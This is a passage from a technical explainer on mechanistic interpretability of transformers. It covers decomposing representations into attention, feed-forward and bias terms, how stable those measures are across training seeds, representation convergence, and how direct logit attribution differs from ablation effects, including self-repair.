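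The model gives "the" a logit of 5 when it uses only the feed-forward term, so it always predicts "the". Adding the bias term removes the 5, and the model is then always right. A new classifier trained on the feed-forward term alone can also always be right, because it can learn to ignore the first number. The feed-forward term therefore contains the necessary information, but the model's own output weights can't use it without the bias term.

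The BERT results fit this explanation. Adding the bias term to the feed-forward term raises accuracy from 1.36% to 48.78% with BERT's own weights, but makes no difference with new ones. Without the bias term, adding the feed-forward term to attention lowers accuracy from 39.64% to 22.20%. BERT's output weights therefore seem to depend on the feed-forward and bias terms being present together. BERT's use of the same table for input embeddings and output vectors may also affect the results, but Mickus and colleagues left this for later work.

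The input term's 15.06% accuracy is about what one would expect from a term with no information about context. A classifier can copy the input whenever it is not the mask token, which is correct for the 10% of word pieces left unchanged. For the 80% that are masked, it can guess "the", which is correct about 6% of the time, for a total accuracy of 14.8%.

For word senses, attention alone scored 0.73 points higher than the full representation. The standard deviations over the five runs were 0.24 and 0.10, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. It shrank to 0.13 points with a simpler method that assigns each word the most common sense among its five nearest neighbours. Always choosing the most frequent sense would score 57%, so the bias term is almost useless for this task despite its large share of the representation. A term's importance score is therefore a poor guide to how useful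 the term is for a task.

The classifiers based on the attention term and on the feed-forward term mostly gave the same answers. The two terms therefore seem to contain much of the same information about word senses, though it seems slightly easier to use in the attention term.

### Finding names, before and after fine-tuning

The third test was named entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying the names of people, places and other things in a text. Mickus and colleagues compared the original BERT with the version fine-tuned for this task on a different dataset. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which penalises both missed and false entities and weights every entity type equally.

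| Terms used | Original BERT | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32.91 ± 1.55 | 39.28 ± 0.66 |
| Feed-forward | 30.76 ± 0.93 | 38.68 ± 0.95 |
| Attention + feed-forward + biases | 29.20 ± 7.83 | 37.35 ± 0.62 |
| Full representation | 32.30 ± 1.14 | 38.52 ± 0.62 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped both terms, raising the feed-forward term by 7.9 points and the attention term by 6.4. The order of the terms is much less certain, because after fine-tuning attention leads the full representation by 0.76 points, about as much as a single term varies between runs. The spread of 7.83 comes from one run that scored 13.63, while the other four scored between 31 and 34. Mickus and colleagues attribute the high variance to the small training set.

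### What these results leave open

All of these results come from one pretrained BERT model and its fine-tuned versions. The five runs repeated only the training of the classifier, so they don't show whether the attention and feed-forward sublayers would have the same roles in another BERT trained from a different seed.

A classifier's accuracy also measures what the classifier can extract from a term, which may differ from what the model uses. The decomposition assigns information to the term whose sublayers wrote it last, regardless of where it came from. Only attention moves information between positions, so everything the feed-forward term contains about the surrounding words must have come through attention. The term's 53.77% accuracy shows that feed-forward sublayers turn this information into a form that suits word prediction, but not that they could work without attention.

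Finally, each term sums the outputs of twelve layers, so opposite outputs can cancel. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) therefore measured the accuracy of each head and feed-forward sublayer separately in larger language models. It found that single components can outperform the full model, much as attention alone did in BERT. Two slightly different prompts for classifying news gave Llama-2-7B accuracies of 39% and 89%, but the accuracies of the individual components were highly correlated between the prompts. This suggests that the full model can perform poorly even when some of its components remain accurate.

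### A sum head and a difference head

Researchers can examine every term of the sum if the model is small enough. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward sublayers or normalisation. Each model reads two names, then one of them again, and must output the other name. For example, the answer after "John Mary Mary" is "John". The task used six names, and each representation had eight numbers.

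With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it was always right. To find out how, Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions of the right name $r$ and the wrong name $w$. The first head wrote mainly their sum and the second mainly their difference, so that

$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r .$$

The first head scores both names above the other four but doesn't distinguish between them. The second raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's, so the two heads' effects on the wrong name cancel when the model adds their outputs.

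The simple measures would not reveal this division of labour. If $r$ and $w$ are equally long and at right angles, both heads have a norm ratio of 0.71, a cosine of 0.71 with the total and an importance score of 0.5. To tell the heads apart, one has to know which directions represent the names.

The formula is an idealisation. A pure difference would put the right name first without the other head, and the second head's actual output also leaned towards the right name and towards the sum. Adhikari did not remove either head from the trained model, so it is unclear how much the model depends on each. The training data also included all 60 possible sequences. A two-head model trained without position information reached about 70%, and its heads behaved similarly to each other.

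### Roles confirmed by intervention

More recent studies have also changed the components they identified. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They used direct logit attribution, passing each attention head's contribution through the output weights to see which moves it made more or less likely.

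Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on one region of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns, and lowered the logits of digits already present there. Ablating three of these heads, by replacing each head's output with its average over other puzzles, raised the logits of illegal moves in the head's own region by 0.94 to 1.69 and lowered those in a comparable region by 0.11 to 0.22.

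In the last feed-forward sublayer, by contrast, 91 neurons determine which cell the model fills next. Each cell has one or two of these neurons, which become active when only one digit is still possible there. Each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell almost equally, by about 3 according to its output vector, so it does not pick the digit. The correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.77% of such cases before this sublayer.

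To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 positions with two such cells and ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of that move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the move in the other cell rose by 0.66. So in this model, attention heads apply the rules and feed-forward neurons select the move, and controlled tests supported both roles.

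In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found another difference between the roles of attention and feed-forward sublayers in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They studied how the model reassembles a word split into two tokens, such as "po" and "or". They measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the representation of the second token and that of the same word given as a single token. They then used activation patching, copying the output of one component from a run where reassembly had succeeded into a run where it had failed.

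| Pair of words | What differs | Gap closed by the attention output | Gap closed by the feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| po\|or and err\|or | First piece | 53% | At most 28% |
| fo\|lder and fo\|od | Last piece | 1% | 53% |

The attention figures and the 53% for feed-forward are for the model's second layer, and the 28% is the highest for any layer. So attention brings in information about the first piece, and the feed-forward sublayer combines that information with the last piece. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, though in some models they spanned up to ten layers.

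Patching three second-layer heads together closed 39% of the gap, although their outputs had an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding of the complete word. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the alignment is real but tiny. A search for important heads based on the angle between their outputs and the expected result would probably have missed these three.

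### Do the roles carry over to other tasks and models?

A component's role can change with the task. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples. Some heads supported the correct answer and others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. But when the smallest model had to name antonyms, one of these groups turned out to support the correct answer.

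Fine-tuning seems to change roles less. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. They scored each component by how well its direct contribution alone picked the correct definition of a medical term, and the same three heads and one feed-forward sublayer scored highest in both models. The fine-tuned model relied more on components that favoured classifying words as jargon, and did slightly worse overall. Reducing the weights of these components brought its performance level with the original model's.

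In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed the information that attention brings in from other positions, starting at different depths of a GPT-style model. The later they started, the less the predictions generally changed, which is consistent with attention gathering context early and feed-forward sublayers refining the result. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) set components to zero one at a time and attributed 65% of the total effect on grammatical transformations to feed-forward sublayers and 35% to attention.

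But such percentages depend on the architecture. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer models to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Attention supplied about 40% of the correct logit in a model with an ordinary feed-forward sublayer, and about 60% in one with a mixture of four experts and the same total number of parameters. Removing the feed-forward part confirmed the shift, since the ordinary model then got only 11.9% of the digits right, close to chance, while the mixture-of-experts model still got 44.3%. Assigning tokens to experts at random during training gave a similar result (49.1%), so the shift does not depend on what the router learns.

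The sublayer that contributes more to the logit also doesn't necessarily determine the answer. At the tens digit, the ordinary feed-forward sublayer contributed about 60% of the correct logit, but replacing its output with its output from a different sum changed the predicted digit in only about a tenth of cases, compared with half for attention.

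## Do norms and angles explain translation quality, and do they hold across training runs?

Most of the findings so far come from single trained models, and another run of the same training might have produced different lengths and angles. Mickus and Vázquez examined this by training six translation models and tracking the norm ratio and the cosine throughout training.

### The six models

All six models translate into English. Three were trained on the same 5 million Russian–English sentence pairs and differ only in their random seed. The other three were trained on Slavic languages (33 million pairs), Indo-European languages (58 million) and a wide mix of languages (76 million). These datasets also include Russian, so Mickus and Vázquez could test all six models on the same 19,425 Russian sentences with English reference translations. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights,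 every 1,000 training steps.

The models use the original post-norm design, with a six-layer encoder for the source sentence and a six-layer decoder that generates the translation. Each decoder layer has an extra attention sublayer over the encoder's output, so the component-wise decomposition of a decoder representation has five terms: the input embedding, attention to the source, attention to the English words so far, the feed-forward sublayers, and the biases. The token-wise decomposition, which uses Oh and Schuler's tangents, has three terms, for the source tokens, the target tokens, and the biases. Two measures for each of the eight terms give sixteen averages per checkpoint.

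### Forced decoding and beam search

In forced decoding, the model receives the reference translation and predicts each word from the reference words before it. In beam search, it builds its own translation, keeping the twelve most promising partial versions at each step. Mickus and Vázquez expected the two procedures to involve different computations and therefore different norms and angles.

For every checkpoint, they averaged each measure over the test set under both decoding procedures, then correlated the two series of averages. The rank correlation was above 0.986 for every model, term and measure. The ordinary correlation was above 0.901 everywhere and below 0.99 in only 7 of the 96 cases, 6 of which involved the input term. They concluded that the decompositions do not depend on the decoding procedure.

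However, a constant difference between the two decoding procedures doesn't affect the correlation. If a term's average cosine at three checkpoints were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under forced decoding, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 under beam search, the correlation would be 1 even though the cosines differ by 0.3 at every checkpoint. The result therefore shows that the averages rise and fall together during training, but not that they are equal. Averaging over thousands of sentences also hides any differences between the procedures on individual sentences.

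### Quality on the whole test set

For the second test, Mickus and Vázquez sampled pairs of checkpoints from each run. They correlated the difference in a measure between the two checkpoints with the difference in translation quality, and took the absolute value of the correlation. They scored quality with BLEU, chrF++ and COMET. chrF++ compares short sequences of characters and words with the reference translation, and COMET is a neural network that rates translations. The table shows some of the component-wise results for BLEU.

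| Term and measure | Russian, three seeds | Slavic | Indo-European | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source attention, cosine | 0.715, 0.683, 0.721 | 0.509 | 0.642 | 0.687 |
| Target attention, norm ratio | 0.743, 0.801, 0.754 | 0.654 | 0.753 | 0.459 |
| Feed-forward, norm ratio | 0.576, 0.319, 0.566 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.379 |
| Biases, cosine | 0.247, 0.095, 0.413 | 0.158 | 0.187 | 0.425 |

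Many of the correlations are high, but some vary greatly between seeds. Mickus and Vázquez cite the correlation for the cosine of the bias term, which ranges from 0.095 to 0.413 across the three Russian runs. They take this as a sign that the relation between geometry and quality is not systematic.

The bias term is a weak example of instability, because its length and direction depend partly on the choice to include the means that the normalisations subtract. The order of the seeds also changes with the quality score. With COMET, the three correlations are 0.039, 0.218 and 0.192, so the run that had the lowest value now has the highest. The first two rows of the table are much more stable. The norm ratio of the source term in the token-wise decomposition is a better example of instability, since its correlation with COMET is 0.204, 0.013 and 0.616 in the three runs.

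A high correlation within one run doesn't show that a measure explains quality. Translations improve during training while norms and angles drift, so anything else that changes steadily, even the number of training steps, would also correlate with quality. Sampling pairs of checkpoints doesn't remove this shared trend. And because the correlations have no sign, a measure that rises with quality in one run but falls as quality rises in another can look consistent across runs.

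Mickus and Vázquez also found that the two decompositions disagree about the target side. In the Indo-European model, the cosine of the target attention term has a correlation of only 0.007 with BLEU, while the cosine of the target token term has a correlation of 0.486. In the first Russian run, the correlations are 0.348 for the attention term and 0.030 for the token term. There is little reason to expect the two terms to agree, because they measure different things. After the first layer, target attention also moves information from the source sentence between positions, and information about the target tokens also travels through the embeddings and the feed-forward sublayers.

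### Quality of single sentences

An explanation of a model's behaviour should also work for particular inputs. Mickus and Vázquez therefore took 3,000 sentences, chose two random checkpoints for each sentence in every run, and correlated the difference in COMET score between the checkpoints with the difference in each measure. Comparing checkpoints on the same sentence removes effects of its length or difficulty.

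The correlations were much lower than on the whole test set, and none reached 0.30. With 3,000 sentences, values below about 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The norm ratios from the token-wise decomposition were weakly but consistently related to quality in the Russian runs:

| Token-wise term | Russian, three seeds | Slavic | Indo-European | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tokens | 0.136, 0.117, 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.197 |
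| Target tokens | 0.157, 0.148, 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| Biases | 0.169, 0.156, 0.166 | 0.222 | 0.270 | 0.237 |

Here, models trained from different seeds differ far less from one another than from the models trained on other data, as one would hope with a useful measure. But a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks, so it is almost no help in judging a particular sentence.

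In a variant of this test, the two checkpoints processed different sentences, so the comparison mixes differences between checkpoints with differences between sentences. The correlation between quality and the cosine of the target attention term varied widely across runs, from 0.420 in the first Russian run to 0.062 and 0.032 in the other two.

Translation quality is also an indirect measure of what a model does. A translation can score low because the reference uses different words, even if the model produced it in the usual way. Weak correlations with COMET therefore don't rule out that norms and angles are related to which words the model chooses.

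### Comparing whole training histories

In the last test, Mickus and Vázquez compared how the measures develop throughout training. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches one series of numbers to match another as closely as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 2, 3) have a distance of 0, because the second series only stays at 1 for longer. Two models can therefore count as similar even if one learns more slowly.

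The six models form 15 pairs, three of which contain two Russian runs. If training data affect the measures more than the seed does, the distances within these three pairs should be smaller than the others. A permutation test measures how often three distances picked at random from the 15 are as small as the Russian ones. The p-values for the component-wise decomposition are as follows.

| | Input | Source attention | Target attention | Feed-forward | Biases |
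|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.002 | 0.367 | 0.352 | 0.108 | 0.022 |
| Norm ratio | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.297 |

Six of the ten p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The token-wise decomposition has six p-values, all between 0.222 and 0.503, so none is significant. Mickus and Vázquez found the evidence for geometry-based explanations weak and not robust, since the choice of decomposition can change a p-value by up to two orders of magnitude.

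The results for the component-wise norm ratios are more favourable than this summary suggests. There are 455 ways to pick three distances out of 15, so the lowest p-value the test can produce is 1/455, or about 0.002. In all four cases with this value, the three Russian pairs are the closest of all. The first Russian run shares its seed number with the Slavic, Indo-European and multilingual models, but in these cases it was still closer to the other Russian runs.

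On the other hand, the test overstates the evidence because it treats the 15 distances as unrelated, even though an unusual model would be far from all five others. A stricter test would shuffle the models instead of the distances. There are only 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.05. Three seeds are too few to settle whether the measures depend more on the data or on the seed. This comparison also makes it hard for the Russian runs to stand out, because the other models were learning to translate into the same language and partly from the same source language.

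### Do other models agree across seeds?

Larger collections of training runs now exist. The MultiBERTs, for example, are 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) released nine new runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size with the original runs. The seed determines both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

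Training runs with different random seeds had similar average accuracy, except for two runs of the largest model that became unstable. Simple classifiers could also extract about the same information from the runs' representations, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. But the runs often chose different answers to the same multiple-choice questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

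This weakens an assumption behind the translation experiments. Mickus and Vázquez expected models trained on the same data to have the same geometry, but such models may behave differently on particular inputs. If two runs give different answers, accurate explanations of those answers should differ too. Differences in norms and angles therefore count against an explanation only once the runs have been shown to behave alike on the inputs in question.

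Some simple statistics of the weights did change in a regular way during training. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics such as the norm of each checkpoint's weights to divide training into phases. Within each model size, the phases mostly changed at about the same step in every run. The two unstable runs departed from this pattern long before their accuracy suffered. However, predicting a run's final accuracy in this way required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the prediction depended largely on these two runs. The norm of the weights can also change without any change in a component's contribution.

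Attention heads can also develop on a similar schedule across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of the smallest Pythia model.

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most of them and 5 for the two largest. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average cosine between a head's attention weights and those of its match was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers also differed most from one another within the same model, so there were fewer near-duplicates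 to match.

The residual stream agreed better across runs than the heads did, but Bali and colleagues measured the two differently, so part of this gap may come from the measures. They also found that AdamW, a training method that controls the size of the weights, reduced the norms of head outputs and made heads in deeper models more alike across runs, while perplexity hardly changed. The norm of a head's output can therefore depend on a training setting that has little effect on how well the model predicts text. Because they compared training methods, this result doesn't show how much norm ratios vary between seeds.

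### Similar representations from different contributions

To compare residual streams, Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each model. In the simplest version, each entry is the dot product of two representations after subtracting the average representation. Writing $K^A$ and $K^B$ for the tables of two models, the score is

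$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{p,q} K^A_{pq}\, K^B_{pq}}{\lVert K^A \rVert\, \lVert K^B \rVert} ,$$

which is the cosine between the two tables if one treats each as a long vector. Like the norm ratio and the cosine, CKA does not change under a rotation or a common rescaling, so two models can have a CKA of 1 even if they use different coordinates.

Representations from two training runs can also have a CKA of 1 even if their components contribute very different amounts. Suppose both runs process the words "cat", "dog" and "truck", and each representation is the sum of an attention term and a feed-forward term.

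| Word | Run 1: attention + feed-forward = total | Run 2: attention + feed-forward = total |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3.2, 0) + (0.8, 0) = (4, 0) | (0, 0.8) + (0, 3.2) = (0, 4) |
| dog | (3.2, 2.4) + (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) | (−0.6, 0.8) + (−2.4, 3.2) = (−3, 4) |
| truck | (0, 4) + (0, 1) = (0, 5) | (−1, 0) + (−4, 0) = (−5, 0) |

In both runs, "cat" is 3 away from "dog" and 6.4 away from "truck". But attention has a norm ratio of 0.8 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. This is possible because the similarity between two inputs $p$ and $q$ depends only on their totals:

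$$e_p \cdot e_q = \Big(\sum_i z_{i,p}\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_j z_{j,q}\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j z_{i,p} \cdot z_{j,q} ,$$

where $z_{i,p}$ is the contribution of component $i$ to input $p$. Moving part of a contribution from one component to another changes the individual products but not their sum.

Conversely, if we rotated both contributions to "truck" in the first run and left the other words alone, "truck" would move relative to "cat" and "dog", but every norm ratio would stay the same. A stable residual stream is therefore compatible with the variation that Mickus and Vázquez found, and is little evidence about whether the components' norms are stable.

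### Do different models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable. As evidence, they found that image and language models agreed more about which inputs are similar as they improved.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 1,024 images with captions, using 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. They pointed out that larger models can appear more similar by chance, because wider representations raise measures such as CKA even for unrelated data, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and recorded how high the best match scored. They then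 rescaled any score $s$ above the chance threshold $c$ to $(s - c)/(1 - c)$.

After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the capability of the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure that counts how many of their ten most similar inputs an image and its caption share kept its correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

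In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all inputs with the shortest network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that larger models share more of these links too. They then gave shared pairs less weight when the models disagreed on distance. When a 10% difference reduced a pair's weight to 0.39, the score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the trees. A stricter requirement will always lower the score, but the increase with model size also became weaker. So the models mainly agree on which inputs belong together.

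Later work disputes parts of both results. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared tree links connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of agreement on a larger scale. They also attribute the loss of the CKA trend to the correction itself. Its threshold comes from the layers that match best by chance, which may differ from the layers where the real pairs match best. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they regard convergence on the overall geometry as an open question.

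The neighbour measure has problems too. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap drops sharply on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays the same. This is partly because the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set, so the measure requires agreement on finer distinctions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects on philosophical grounds that even real convergence would not show that the models represent a single underlying reality, because they might share spurious correlations.

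These studies compare whole representations, usually after scaling each one to length 1, which discards the norm of the total as well as the norms of its parts. They do show that whether two models are alike depends on the property being compared. Shi and colleagues also proved that in a simple linear network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. Several of their predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the assumptions of their proofs.

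### Does the explanation have to be high-dimensional?

From their experiments, Mickus and Vázquez infer that linear decompositions must rely on "non-straightforward, high-dimensional relationships". The argument has three steps:

1. Linear decompositions explain how a model behaves.
2. Simple properties such as norms and angles give no coherent picture.
3. The explanation must therefore lie in relationships between the vectors that these properties do not capture.

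The experiments provide evidence only about the second step. Without the first, the same results also fit a more sceptical reading, in which the decompositions are correct as algebra but do not explain behaviour. Mickus and Vázquez raise this possibility when they ask whether the decompositions merely reflect the architecture. They did not look for a high-dimensional relationship that predicts what the models do, or change a contribution to see whether the output changes as expected, and one of these would be needed to tell the two readings apart.

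Even the second step holds only in part. Some measures tracked translation quality similarly in all three Russian runs, and most component-wise norm ratios also developed similarly. The inconsistent results may also have other causes. Each component-wise term adds up the outputs of six layers, so opposite outputs can cancel, and in post-norm models the size of a term depends on how many normalisations follow it. Measuring single heads in a larger pre-norm model might give clearer results, or even less consistent ones.

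Other studies count against the sceptical reading, at least for small models. The decomposition helped explain Adhikari's name-completion model and Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model once the researchers compared contributions with directions of known meaning. Ablation confirmed the explanation for the Sudoku model.

But such a comparison can still produce a single number, such as the amount that a head adds to the logit of a certain word. The argument therefore leaves out the possibility that norm ratios and cosines fail because they compare each contribution with the total, rather than because one number is too few. The direction of the total need not matter to any later part of the model. Mickus and Vázquez could have measured how much each term in the translation models adds to the logit of the next word. They did not include such a measure, so their results do not show that an explanation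 has to be high-dimensional.

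## Does a component's direct contribution to the output predict what happens when it is removed?

In trained models, removing a head that directly adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" often lowers that logit by much less than 2, and sometimes raises it. Researchers nevertheless often use direct logit attribution, the amount that a component adds to a logit, to predict the effect of removing the component.

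### Three ways to measure an effect

Let $e$ be the last representation before the final normalisation, and let $z$ be one component's contribution to it. The normalisation divides a vector $v$ by the number $\sigma(v)$. Let $w$ be a token's output vector multiplied by the gain. If we ignore means and biases, the token's logit is $w \cdot e / \sigma(e)$.

Direct logit attribution passes only the contribution through the output weights and keeps the scale from the finished run:

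$$\text{DLA}(z) = \frac{w \cdot z}{\sigma(e)} .$$

The direct effect subtracts the contribution from the final sum and computes the scale again:

$$\text{DE}(z) = \frac{w \cdot e}{\sigma(e)} - \frac{w \cdot (e - z)}{\sigma(e - z)} .$$

The total effect compares two runs of the model. In the second run, one removes the contribution where the component writes it and lets everything after it react:

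$$\text{TE}(z) = \text{logit in the normal run} - \text{logit in the run without } z .$$

Some researchers also use "direct effect" for the version with the fixed scale.

For example, suppose two components contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the model uses RMSNorm, and the token's output vector is (0, 1). The total is (3, 4), its root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, and the logit is 4/3.54 = 1.13.

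| Contribution removed | Attribution | Scale without it | Logit without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 | −0.28 |
| (0, 4) | 1.13 | 2.12 | 0 | 1.13 |

The first contribution has an attribution of 0, because it adds nothing to the coordinate from which the logit is read. Removing it still raises the logit from 1.13 to 1.41, because the model then divides the other contribution by a smaller number.

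In general, the logit after the removal is

$$\frac{\sigma(e)}{\sigma(e - z)} \big( \text{logit} - \text{DLA}(z) \big) .$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive an equivalent formula and point out that even a tiny change in scale can matter, because the scale multiplies the whole logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 of a logit of 15. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the ratio of the scales is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

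The same change in scale causes a much smaller error if we measure the difference between two logits. If the head adds 0.5 to a difference of 2, removing it leaves 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53, a fall of 0.47 instead of 0.5. Taking the difference also cancels anything that a component adds equally to all logits, which has no effect on the probabilities.

### The error in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured how much each attention head's attribution in GPT-2 Small differed from its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30 to 66%. They measured single logits, so the error may well be smaller for differences between logits.

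The error was 0% in the model fine-tuned to remove normalisation. This follows from the algebra, because a fixed scale makes the two formulas identical. A control model, fine-tuned for the same 300 steps with its normalisation in place, had an error of 58%, so the fine-tuning itself did not reduce the error.

As with GPT-2 Medium, removing normalisation made predictions only slightly worse. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.080 without normalisation, compared with 3.013 for the control. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the losses were 2.505 and 2.480. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. GPT-2 XL without normalisation also had such high losses on a few sequences from another collection of text that its average loss there was 130. When Baroni and colleagues removed all sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, the average fell to a normal 2.40.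 The attributions are exact only for the model without normalisation, whose components may work somewhat differently from those of the original GPT-2.

Removing normalisation did not help with attribution patching, a fast estimate of what activation patching would show. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to an activation $a$, and assumes that the output changes in a straight line:

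$$\text{estimated effect} = \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) .$$

On 480 name-completion prompts, the estimates for GPT-2 Small were no better without normalisation. The improvement averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining nonlinearities, such as the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feed-forward sublayers, must therefore cause most of the error. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused many of the errors because lengthening a vector without turning it leaves its normalised version unchanged. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero, even though replacing the vector with a very different one can change the output a lot.

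### Neurons that work through the scale

Some neurons in trained models resemble the contribution (3, 0), which affects the logits only through the scale. Suppose the toy model has a second token with the output vector (0, −1). The first token then has a probability of 91% with the contribution and 94% without it. The contribution therefore makes the model less confident without changing which token ranks first.

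*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work. They are in the last feed-forward sublayer and have unusually large output weights, but they write almost entirely to directions that the model's output vectors hardly use. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768. Writing to these directions lengthens the representation, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits together.

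To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first with the scale recomputed and then with the scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six confidence neurons, it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found neurons of the same kind in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. On text that repeats itself, confidence neurons reduced the model's confidence that the repetition would continue, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

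Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. Ablating three confidence neurons changed the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without normalisation. That version was also too confident. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that the neurons' lost effect is only part of the reason.

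Direct logit attribution gives confidence neurons a score near zero, even though they are in the last layer, where one would expect the method to work best.

### How later components change the result

A component's direct effect, even when calculated exactly, can differ from its total effect because later components take its output as input. Suppose a component directly adds 1 to a logit, the scale stays fixed, and one later component also affects the logit.

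| What the later component does | Its part of the logit before the removal | After the removal | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first component | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Builds on it | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Opposes it | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Replaces it when it is missing | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The first component has an attribution of 1 in every row, but its total effect ranges from 0.3 to 1.5. In the last two rows, changes in later components make up for part of the removed contribution, which researchers call self-repair.

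McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one sublayer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how the logit of the model's original answer changed.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18, for instance, made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the logit of the answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together offset about 70% of the drop in the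 answer's logit.

The later layers' compensation was quite regular. The direct effect of layer 23's attention sublayer (out of 32 layers) on a prompt explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Direct and total effects also differed in the early layers, but for another reason. Later layers build on the early layers' outputs, so the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

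The model was not exposed to this kind of damage during training. It was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network and that earlier researchers had proposed as the cause.

### Single heads

Replacing a whole sublayer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's attribution when the head is ablated. If ablation removes a head's attribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

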